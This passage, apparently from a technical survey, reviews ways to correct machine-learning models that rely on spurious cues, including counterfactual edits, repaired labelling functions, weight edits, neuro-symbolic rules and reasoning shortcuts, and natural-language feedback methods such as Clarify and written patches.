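Suppose a model classifies biographies as describing attorneys or paralegals, and in its training data 95% of the attorneys were women and 95% of the paralegals were men. For a biography whose job details alone suggest a 70% chance of attorney, an ideal model of those data would predict 98% if the subject is a woman and 11% if the subject is a man. The average of the two predictions is 54%, whatever the subject's gender. This is less confident than the correct 70%, but Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such averages rank biographies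 in the right order.

They tested six language models fine-tuned on data with shortcuts of this strength, then reversed the shortcut. Claude Opus changed the gender in the biographies. The models' ranking score, the measure used in the pneumonia study, rose from 0.27 to 0.93, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. In a second task, the models judged solutions to maths problems, and the spurious cue was the user's stated opinion of the solution. Averaging raised the score from 0.06 to 0.73.

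This takes very little human work, but someone must first suspect that gender matters and ask for the edit. The film-review editors didn't need that kind of prior knowledge.

### Images that a program edits and a person judges

Few people can convincingly edit a tissue image, but an expert can often say whether somebody else's edit has changed the diagnosis. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* uses this in a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which repeats five steps:

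1. **Choose.** A program takes a training image and picks a different class as the target.
2. **Edit.** An image generator alters the image until the classifier predicts the target class.
3. **Judge.** A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the feature that really determines the class has changed.
4. **Add.** If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
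5. **Retrain.** The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and the teacher's judgements on separate images help to decide which version to keep.

For example, a classifier for blond hair may rely on gender. When the generator tries to make a blond woman look "not blond" to this classifier, it may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and keeps the label, which adds a case that was rare in the training data. The teacher doesn't have to suspect that gender is the problem, because the generator changes whatever the classifier relies on.

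The method can also deal with cues that marks cannot isolate. One test dataset contained 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles. The number of cell layers determines a follicle's class, but mature follicles are usually larger too, so a classifier can rely on size instead. An outline around the follicle covers both cues, whereas an edit can change the size without changing the number of layers.

The table gives average group accuracy on five datasets. In the first four, the researchers used 1,000 images and a strong spurious correlation. The RR-ClArC method penalises a network's sensitivity to a known spurious cue in its internal features.

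| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Cancer tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random image changes | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

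The last method came first on four of the five datasets, even though the three above it had perfect group labels. It also worked when the rare groups were empty, where Deep Feature Reweighting has no examples to learn from. But the teacher that judged the images was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation, rather than a person. A developer who had such a network would have little need to correct the first one.

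The researchers compared four teachers on the simplest dataset, where the classifier must judge the brightness of a square and the background's brightness is the spurious cue. They tried the oracle, a human, a program that checked whether the edit fell mainly on the square, and a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random. The first three improved the classifier in a single round, with the oracle doing best, while the random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance.

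This shows that the content of the judgements matters, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of judgement from that of augmentation, because a random teacher also adds wrong labels. The random image changes in the table are a better control because they came from the same kind of image generator and kept the right labels, but did not target the classifier's weaknesses. They helped on two datasets and made no difference on the other three.

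The results depend as much on the generator as on the teacher. With three older generators, accuracy on cancer tissue was 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3%, no better than without any correction. An expert can reject a false edit only if the generator produces one that reveals the fault. Correction also improved classifiers built on a large pretrained tissue model by only 2.7 to 4.6 points, compared with 23.4 points for a network trained from scratch.

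Judging an image should take much less time than marking or editing a text, but the researchers give no time per judgement. At five seconds each, 1,000 judgements would take about 80 minutes. At the measured speeds, marking 1,000 film reviews would take 51 hours and editing them would take 83. But telling whether a square has become brighter is much easier than counting cell layers in a follicle. A tired expert who accepts false edits would also leave the shortcut in place. The section "What happens when correction methods are tested on the same data?" describes an independent test of the method.

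## What does stating a rule fix, and how can a model obey the rule and still fail?

A mark or an edit usually concerns one example, but a rule can cover every example at once. A person might state that reviews containing the word "waste" are negative, that a car must stop at a red light, or that an object's shape is irrelevant. An engineer can use such a rule to write labels, change the training objective, restrict which evidence the model uses, or edit the model's weights. Each of these uses requires a rule precise enough for a program to apply. People can also describe errors informally ("Can people correct a model by describing its mistakes?") or give language models written principles ("For language models, do examples or reasons carry over better to new situations?").

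### Rules that write labels

In weak supervision, short programs called labelling functions label examples in place of people. Each function either labels an example or abstains. A system such as Snorkel combines their outputs into one label per example, and an engineer trains a model on these labels.

*Refining Labeling Functions With Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives three rules, called labelling functions, for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first labels a review positive if it contains "star" or "stars". The second labels it negative if it contains "waste", and the third labels it negative if it contains "poorly", "useless", "horrible" or "money". Snorkel combined the rules' outputs and mislabelled three of five sample reviews. Two of the three began with "one star", so the first rule labelled them positive. The other praised a pool as money well spent, so the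 third rule labelled it negative.

The paper introduces RuleCleaner, a program that repairs such rules using a small set of correctly labelled examples. It looks for the fewest changes to the rules' outputs that would give every example enough labels, make a large enough share of those labels correct, and keep each rule accurate enough. It then adds conditions to the rules to produce these changes. In the Amazon example, the repaired rules label a review with "star" negative if it also contains "one", and a review with "money" positive if it also contains "yes", which makes all five labels correct.

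On 11 datasets, RuleCleaner substantially improved the labels with only tens of correct examples. Other programs, including language models, wrote the original rules, so these tests don't show how well RuleCleaner repairs rules written by experts.

Repaired rules can still have exceptions. The new first rule would label "This is the one to buy, five stars" as negative, and would make the same mistake on every similar review. To avoid fitting its few examples too closely, RuleCleaner changes the rules as little as possible and lets some stay wrong on some examples. But it can't correct for an exception that is missing from its labelled examples.

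### Rules edited into the weights

An engineer can also change how a trained model responds to a particular feature. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Santurkar and colleagues (2021) on a classifier that fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels. The engineer edits one layer of the network so that wooden wheels produce the internal activity that goes with a car.

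The layer multiplies its input features k by a table of weights W to give the output Wk. Let k\* be the features that currently give the wrong output and v\* the output they should give. The edited weights are:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The engineer chooses Λ to bring W′k\* as close as possible to v\*. C is the sum of kkᵀ over features the layer has processed before. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on common features, so the model's other behaviour changes little.

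In the two-cue bird model with weights (0.5, 0.5), a waterbird on land has features (1, −1) and scores 0, but it should score 1. Suppose the layer has processed nine birds on their usual backgrounds and one waterbird on land. C then has 10s on its diagonal and 8s elsewhere, so C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, −0.5) and Λ = 1. The new weights are (1, 0), which use only the bird's shape and leave the scores of birds on their usual backgrounds unchanged. If all ten birds had matched their backgrounds, C would have no inverse, so the formula would not work. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model's training data included inputs both with and without the spurious cue.

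Their own method also chooses which layer to edit. It compares the model's predictions on an image containing the spurious cue and on a cleaned copy, estimates which layer's edit would most reduce the difference, and repeats this as the network changes. The person therefore states the rule indirectly, by supplying two images that the model should treat alike.

The researchers tested this on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared beside some benign lesions but no malignant ones. They covered the patches by hand with skin copied from elsewhere in the photograph.

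| Correction | Cleaned images | Accuracy, benign with patches | Accuracy, benign without patches | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.5% | 61.5% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 83.0% | 62.0% | 79.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 64.5% | 53.0% | 80.5% |
| Edits to the last layer only | 10 | 64.5% | 60.0% | 79.5% |
| Edits to the chosen layers | 10 | 62.5% | 61.0% | 80.0% |

Editing the chosen layers reduced the advantage that patches gave from 26 points to 1.5, using only ten cleaned images. But it did not make the network better at recognising benign lesions in images without patches.

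An edit can generalise somewhat beyond the example used to make it. In another test, the researchers trained a network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a small trigger pattern, which could appear in several positions. They then edited the network using one image with the trigger at the bottom right. The trigger's success rate fell from over 99% to 6.4% in that position, and to between 9% and 9.5% in three others.

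### Rules built into training

Many useful rules are about what an image shows rather than its pixels. A concept is a property people can understand, such as "the light is red", that a model computes on the way to its answer. Neuro-symbolic models use a neural network to predict the concepts, then apply logical rules to them. For instance, a driving model might estimate whether there is a red light or a pedestrian, then apply the rule that the car must stop if there is either.

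One way to enforce the rule is the semantic loss, a training penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

semantic loss = −log Σ p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to a combination of concepts c in the input x. The sum covers every combination that is consistent with both the rule and the right answer. An engineer multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss.

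Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2, and the two are independent. The probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the right answer is "stop", the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the right answer is "go", both must be absent, which has a probability of 0.08, so the penalty is −log 0.08, or about 2.53.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the field, points out that the semantic loss is used only during training, so the trained model can still break the rule, especially on out-of-distribution inputs. A logic layer, as in DeepProbLog, derives every answer from the concepts the network reads from the input and gives zero probability to any answer that would break the rule. This guarantee depends on what the network reads, so if the network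 misses a pedestrian, the car can drive on without breaking the rule.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches on pairs of handwritten digits. The models were given the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits, and were trained on the sum of each pair without labels for the individual digits. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On the sums, the model with the semantic loss scored 99.3 and DeepProbLog scored 85.1.

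### Rules about which evidence may count

A rule can also restrict what a model bases its predictions on, as in "never use the shape". Marconato and colleagues cite Stammer and colleagues (2021), who studied models that read concepts well but still relied on a shortcut, and corrected this by adding knowledge to the model. An engineer can enforce such a rule with the kind of penalty used in "right for the right reasons", applied to the model's sensitivity to a concept instead of a pixel.

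Stating a rule can separate cues that marks on an image cannot. An outline around a red cube contains both its colour and its shape, but a model that treats the two as separate concepts can use one without the other.

Friedrich and colleagues' penalties in effect enforced the rule "ignore the grey square", and they worked well partly because a program had the exact location of each square. A rule about shape depends on the model reading shape correctly. If its "colour" reading also responds to shape, the model can obey "never use the shape" and still use shape through that reading.

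### Right answers from misread concepts

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that obeys the given rule and gets the training answers right but misreads the concepts. In the digit experiment, the model with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits. It could, for example, read a 4 and an 8 as a 3 and a 9 and still get 12.

In the smallest case, a model must give the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary digits, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose it learns from the answers alone and ends up reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. An engineer then reuses its readings to compute "and", which is 1 only if both digits are 1.

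| Digits | Right XOR | Digits as read | XOR from readings | Right "and" | "And" from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

Every XOR answer is right, but two of the four "and" answers are wrong. More XOR answers would not help, because the table already covers every possible input.

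If the same network reads each digit separately, a single digit label solves the problem. Such a network could read 0 and 1 correctly, swap them, or read both as the same number. The XOR answers rule out reading both as the same number, and labelling one image of a 0 rules out the swap.

A network that reads both digits together has far more freedom, because it can misread each pair in its own way. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a formula for counting the ways such a network can read its inputs and still get every answer right:

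number of solutions = the product, over all answers y, of |S_y| to the power (|S_y| − ν_y)

Here |S_y| is the number of concept combinations that lead to answer y, and ν_y is the number of those with concept labels. Each XOR answer comes from two pairs of digits, so without labels there are 2² × 2² = 16 solutions, only one of which is correct. Labelling one pair leaves eight, and only labelling all four guarantees the correct solution. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with every extra binary concept and reaches about 2.1 million for a model with 21.

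Reasoning shortcuts can be dangerous when people reuse a model's learned concepts under a new rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that classifies pedestrians as red lights. It still stops for them, so its driving looks correct. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

### Four causes and their remedies

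Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four factors, each of which suggests a remedy: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the training objective, and the design of the network that extracts the concepts.

A rule allows shortcuts when different combinations of concepts give the same answer. Training on a second task can reduce this ambiguity. If two digits add up to 9, ten ordered pairs are possible, but if their product is also 20, the digits must be 4 and 5 in some order. In one test, three types of model learned from the sums of a few digit pairs, the products, or both. All three scored 0.0 on the digits with sums alone and between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone. With both, they scored at least 98.3.

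Better coverage can also help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a model that reads each digit separately and has been trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The model could misread these digits in many ways and still get both sums right. Two well-chosen sums can rule out these misreadings without labels for the four digits. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the model to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

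One way to change the objective is to add a reconstruction penalty, which requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts. This discourages the model from reading two different digits as the same number. It doesn't prevent swaps, because a model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 can still redraw both. When the model reads three binary digits together, perfect reconstruction reduces the number of ways to satisfy the XOR rule from 65,536 to 576, only one of which is correct.

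One design change is to have the network read each object separately. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the XOR of three digits and on ordinary addition, with every combination of digits in the training data. They kept only models that got nearly every answer right. All the XOR models and at least 82.9% of each type of addition model learned a shortcut when the network read the digits together, but none did when it read them separately. If the same network reads each digit, it cannot swap 0 and 1 and still get the XOR right, because flipping all three digits also flips their XOR. In the addition task, pairs of identical digits determine how each digit must be read, since two 3s add up to 6 only if the network reads each as 3.

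But reading digits separately was not enough when the training data contained only the 16 even or odd pairs. The next table gives F1 scores on the digits for models that all read digits separately. Logic tensor networks enforce rules by giving statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The entropy penalty encourages a model to use all ten digits about equally often.

| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
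|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and digit labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and digit labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked for any of the models, and the best combination differed between them. Digit labels were part of every combination that worked well. The semantic loss may have done worse because that model predicts the sum with a separate part of the network, so the digit readings influence the answer less.

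Results on real driving scenes were less encouraging. DeepProbLog had to choose actions such as stopping or turning left, using 21 concepts and a set of traffic rules. It scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. Adding the dataset's concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Models trained with these labels still misread the concepts needed for left turns, because many of the labels wrongly marked those concepts as absent.

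Engineers can need fewer labels if they choose carefully which concepts to label. A model with a reasoning shortcut is often confident in its misreadings, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which concepts need labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes bears, a method that trains several copies of the network and encourages them to find different solutions. In the XOR example, some copies would read a 0 correctly and others would read it as 1, so the engineer would know to ask a person about that digit. In experiments, asking about the concepts on which the copies disagreed required fewer labels than relying on one model's uncertainty.

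### Which sets of rules fix the meaning of concepts?

Engineers can check for reasoning shortcuts before training a model. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a program to list every way of assigning meanings to the network's outputs that satisfies the rules. If the intended assignment is the only one, no reasoning shortcut is possible.

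Suppose four outputs, A to D, should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require that A + D = 3, that B + C = 3, and that each output has a different meaning. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, including one that swaps the meanings of B and C. Stating that B means 1 leaves two, and also stating that A means 0 leaves only the intended one.

Takemura and colleagues prove that, for a set of rules to fix the intended meanings, it is necessary but not sufficient that swapping any two meanings breaks a rule. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, yet (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules as well as (0, 1, 2) does. Labelling one output would determine which of the three is correct.

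Takemura and colleagues applied their program to eight benchmark tasks, then used another program to repair the rules by stating the correct meaning of one output at a time. The XOR task had one shortcut, and one statement removed it. The task with even and odd digits had 35 shortcuts and needed two statements. The driving task had at least 10,000 and needed 21 statements, one for each of its outputs, so its original rules did almost nothing to fix the outputs' meanings.

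The driving result is probably too pessimistic, because for the tasks without digits the researchers used two to eight made-up examples instead of the full training data, and more examples could rule out more shortcuts. The repair program knew the right meanings from the start, whereas in practice a person would have to supply them.

### When the model learns the rule too

When a model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts, concept labels can help it identify the concepts accurately and still leave it with the wrong rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a model that must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data include pairs with two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one, but none with an even digit followed by an odd one.

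Suppose concept labels have taught the model to read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0. The model could still learn to subtract the second reading from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, which is correct for every pair in the training set. The training set has no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, and for those the model gives −1 instead of 1. More concept labels would not expose the error because the readings are already correct. The model needs either an answer for the missing kind of pair or a person to state the rule.

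When a model must learn both the concepts and the rule, there can be far more wrong solutions than when the rule is fixed. According to the introduction, concept labels and extra tasks help but cannot rule out all of these solutions, and nobody knows whether stronger remedies exist.

### When is a rule worth stating?

Rules are most useful when labels are scarce and people already know a constraint that holds under all the conditions the model will face. A few labelling functions can label a large collection of reviews, and a logic layer can ensure that a model never recommends driving on when it has classified the light as red. The evidence that rules also make answers more accurate is weaker. On the driving scenes, DeepProbLog's action score of 71.4 was barely above the 70.8 of a model that used concept labels but no traffic rules. The digit experiments did not include a comparison without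 a rule.

Exceptions to a rule can cause a few wrong answers, but they can do more damage by teaching the network to misread its input. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a red light, and the training data correctly label the scene "go". Under the strict rule, the network from the earlier example has a loss of about 2.53. If it lowers its probability of a red light from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.33. Training therefore encourages the network to misread the light so that its answer fits the rule. Both the logic layer and the semantic loss create this pressure, although an engineer can give the semantic loss a smaller weight to reduce it.

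Marconato and colleagues' analysis assumes that the rule is correct, so it does not measure the danger of a wrong one. Snorkel can outvote a bad labelling function if enough others disagree with it, but a logic layer has no such check. If people expect exceptions, they should either write them into the rule, such as "stop at a red light unless an officer waves you through", or use the rule in a form that other evidence can override. Adding the officer exception also requires the model to recognise an officer's signal, which may need its own labels.

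## Can people correct a model by describing its mistakes?

A logic layer can apply only exactly defined rules. A person reviewing a bird classifier's errors may offer a much vaguer description, such as "it goes wrong when there is water behind the bird". Another model can turn this description into a correction, but the result depends on how well that model interprets the words.

### From a typed phrase to a retrained classifier

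In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind for image classifiers. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well a text matches an image. The user sees photographs from one class, such as landbirds, with correctly classified ones on the left and misclassified ones on the right. If most of the misclassified birds are near water, the user might type "water background" to complete a sentence about what the AI often gets wrong.

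CLIP then scores every landbird in the validation set against the phrase, and a threshold separates the images that match from those that don't. The user sees the two sets and an error score, which measures how well the phrase separates wrong predictions from right ones:

error score = 2 × (balanced accuracy − 0.5)

Suppose the phrase "water background" matches 80% of the misclassified landbirds and 10% of the correctly classified ones. It correctly identifies 80% of the errors and 90% of the correct predictions, so its balanced accuracy is 85% and its error score is 0.7. An uninformative phrase scores 0. The user can try other phrases until the score is high enough.

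Finally, a program uses the phrase and the threshold to split the training images of landbirds in the same way, then retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise the larger of the two subsets' losses. This closely resembles Group DRO, except that CLIP estimates the groups from a phrase instead of people labelling them.

Lee and colleagues tested the system with 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but did not need to know machine learning. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table compares their results with those of other methods that use the same CLIP features.

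| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Class labels only, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of 26 users | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
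| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On CelebA, the users' phrases came within seven points of the methods that use group labels. On Waterbirds, they raised worst-group accuracy by only six points and lowered average accuracy by 12. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used whichever of each person's phrases gave the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. A real user without group labels would have to choose a phrase by its error score. The benefit also depends on the classifier. With a larger CLIP model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.5% with class labels alone and only 81.8% with a phrase from one of the researchers.

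Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully. At that speed, labelling every training image's group would take about 3.5 hours for Waterbirds and 119 hours for CelebA, but the 40 group labels that SpurCon needs would take less than two minutes. Clarify's main advantage over the newest group-label methods is therefore that the user doesn't have to know the spurious cue beforehand, rather than that it saves time. Researchers had long known that gender was a problem on CelebA, but participants also noticed that the classifier often got "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair wrong.

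### Finding unknown cues in ImageNet

Lee and colleagues annotated ImageNet themselves. They used a program to suggest keywords from image captions, then worked through the 100 most promising of the 1,000 classes and found 31 spurious cues. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining with the 31 phrases raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The classifier still got most of the difficult images wrong, even after experts had described its mistakes. CLIP assigned the test images to the difficult groups, so any mistakes in that assignment wouldn't show up in these figures.

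A person still added something that Bias-to-Text, an automatic method, lacked. Bias-to-Text picks keywords from the captions of misclassified images. Its top keyword for bighorn sheep was "goat", which is not really a spurious cue. Retraining with its keywords lowered accuracy on the images they described from 45.2% to 44.3%.

Language models may describe a classifier's mistakes better than people do. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) searches captions or radiology reports for sentences that fit the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones, and GPT-4o uses these sentences to propose descriptions of the classifier's faults. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of the sentences mention chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment. GPT-4o can infer from this that the classifier relies on the tubes and misses patients who have not yet received one. The program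 then estimates which images show a tube and retrains the classifier's last layer on balanced data. Without human feedback, it outperformed several correction methods on six datasets. However, it can only find cues that are mentioned in written records such as captions and reports, so it may miss a metal token, which a radiologist has little reason to mention.

### Written patches for particular inputs

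A description can also take effect without retraining the model each time. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers add sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Each patch has a condition c and a consequence q. For an input x, the patched model gives:

g(x, c) × I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] × f(x)

Here f is the original model's prediction, g is the estimated probability that the condition applies, and I is a new prediction that takes the consequence into account. Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% probability of being positive. If g is 0.9 and I is 0.95, the patched probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 88%. If a review describes police finding a bomb in the restaurant, g should be close to 0, so the original prediction barely changes. When there are several patches,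 the model uses the one with the highest g.

The model first has to learn how to use patches. Murty and colleagues trained it on artificial examples with invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next. The model could therefore get the right answer only by combining the patch with the input.

The researchers wrote their patches for real reviews after inspecting 10 to 20 errors. Patches about low star ratings raised accuracy on reviews that mention stars from 93.1% to 94.5%. Patches that explained slang raised accuracy on reviews containing it from 89.1% to 93.2%, without causing errors when the same words had their literal meaning. Keyword versions of the patches did worse. Like the labelling functions in the previous section, they misclassified reviews such as one whose writer took off a star for the service but praised everything else.

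Together, seven patches also raised a model's F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9 at identifying whether two people in a text were married. But six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, in one case to 49.4, so a developer who adds a single sensible patch could make the model worse. The model often overestimated the probability that a patch applied, but it was better at selecting the best fit from several patches.

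Matching the patches took more than 100 labelled examples for the star reviews and the marriage task. The slang took only 16, but training on slang examples made the model worse at literal uses of the words. Murty and colleagues did not compare how long it takes to write patches and to label examples, and patching also requires someone to write templates for the artificial training examples. They used T5, a model from 2019. Newer language models follow written instructions much better, so a developer might now put the patch in the prompt.

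### Explaining right answers instead of mistakes

People can also write explanations without seeing the model's errors. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce a short explanation before its answer. In one task, the model has to decide whether it makes more sense to jump into a pool in a swimsuit or a snowsuit. The human explanation is that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather.

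Each of four tasks had 1,000 training examples, chosen so that a spurious cue matched the answer perfectly. In one version, every offensive post was long and every inoffensive one was short. The 500 test examples did not have this pattern. The table gives accuracy after training without a spurious cue, and accuracy after training with one, averaged over several cues.

| Task | No cue, answers only | No cue, with explanations | Spurious cue, answers only | Spurious cue, with explanations |
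|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible sentence | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Checking facts | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Natural language inference | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations helped most when the model relied heavily on the spurious cue without them. In the first task it barely used the cues, so there was little to correct. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue in the inference task, explanations raised accuracy only once the correlation between cue and answer exceeded 0.8. Without a spurious cue, explanations usually lowered accuracy by a few points, and by an average of 13.2 points for the smallest version of GPT-3.

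The people who wrote the explanations did not need to know about the cues, one of which was too subtle to spot by reading the text. But they had to explain every training example, which is far more work than typing a phrase into Clarify.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from human knowledge. On fact checking and inference, the explanations raised accuracy by about ten points on average. When the researchers shuffled them among examples with the same answer, so they no longer matched the input, accuracy still rose by about three points. Explanations written by GPT-3, which was given ten human explanations and the right answers, raised accuracy by 8.3 points on fact checking and 10.1 on inference, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. The section "For language models, do examples or reasons carry over better to new situations?" returns to this kind of training.

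### One description per class

Experts such as radiologists rarely have time to mark images one by one. The method in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, CVPR 2026) instead requires one short description of each class. The description of an arthritic knee, for example, mentions narrowed joint spaces and bone spurs.

A program makes a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the classifier and divides it into coloured regions. GPT-4o then uses the X-ray, the regions and the written description to classify each region as relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant regions serve as marks for the "right for the right reasons" penalty, so a description of a few sentences can produce marks for hundreds of images.

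The program selects the images the classifier is most certain about, the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions. In the knee data, 56% of the X-rays chosen this way contained a spurious hospital tag, compared with 25% of those chosen at random and 2% of those the classifier was least certain about.

On handwritten digits with grey squares in the corners, the method came close to the accuracy achieved with perfect marks. The harder tests used 1,000 knee X-rays and 3,600 photographs of skin lesions. Half of the X-rays of healthy knees had a hospital tag, compared with 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. Half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage beside them, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. The appendix to the 2025 version of *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* gives the full results. "Equal groups" means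 training on the same number of images from every group.

| Method | Knees, worst group | Knees, average group | Skin, worst group | Skin, average group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.0% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 74.0% |
| Class descriptions | 19.1% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 74.9% |
| Equal groups | 34.6% | 48.7% | 50.9% | 63.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 4.7% | 56.9% | 31.0% | 72.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 2.6% | 57.1% | 17.7% | 68.7% |

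Class descriptions were the only correction that raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering average group accuracy. But the corrected knee model was still wrong on four in five X-rays in its worst group, while random guessing would be wrong on half. The prompts also described hospital tags and bandages as spurious, so the experiments do not show whether GPT-4o could have identified these cues from the class descriptions alone.

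### Do people notice the right pattern?

Some of Clarify's users typed phrases that were too general to help, such as "birds" for a bird classifier, and some noticed only large, obvious objects. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people identify a real weakness. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images, many of which a model had got wrong, and asked them to describe where it did badly. They then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the class.

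Of the students' 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The share was 35% when students saw random errors, 49% when they saw similar images grouped by one program, and 73% when another program did the grouping. Three students saw each set of 20 images, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets grouped by the programs. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a set were no more likely to be correct. For example, a student may see that most of the failures show broccoli on pizza without seeing the many other pizzas on which the model finds the broccoli.

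Clarify's error score guards against this by testing each phrase on the whole validation class. But the validation images must include cases where the shortcut fails. The Waterbirds validation set has many. If every bird in it matched its background, people would have no errors to describe that revealed the shortcut.

Once a person has noticed a pattern in a model's errors, a program can help find more examples of it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had programs choose which errors an annotator should check for a shared pattern. For several patterns in toxic comment detection, checking the most uncertain cases gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

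### Does the interpreting model understand, and does it share the fault?

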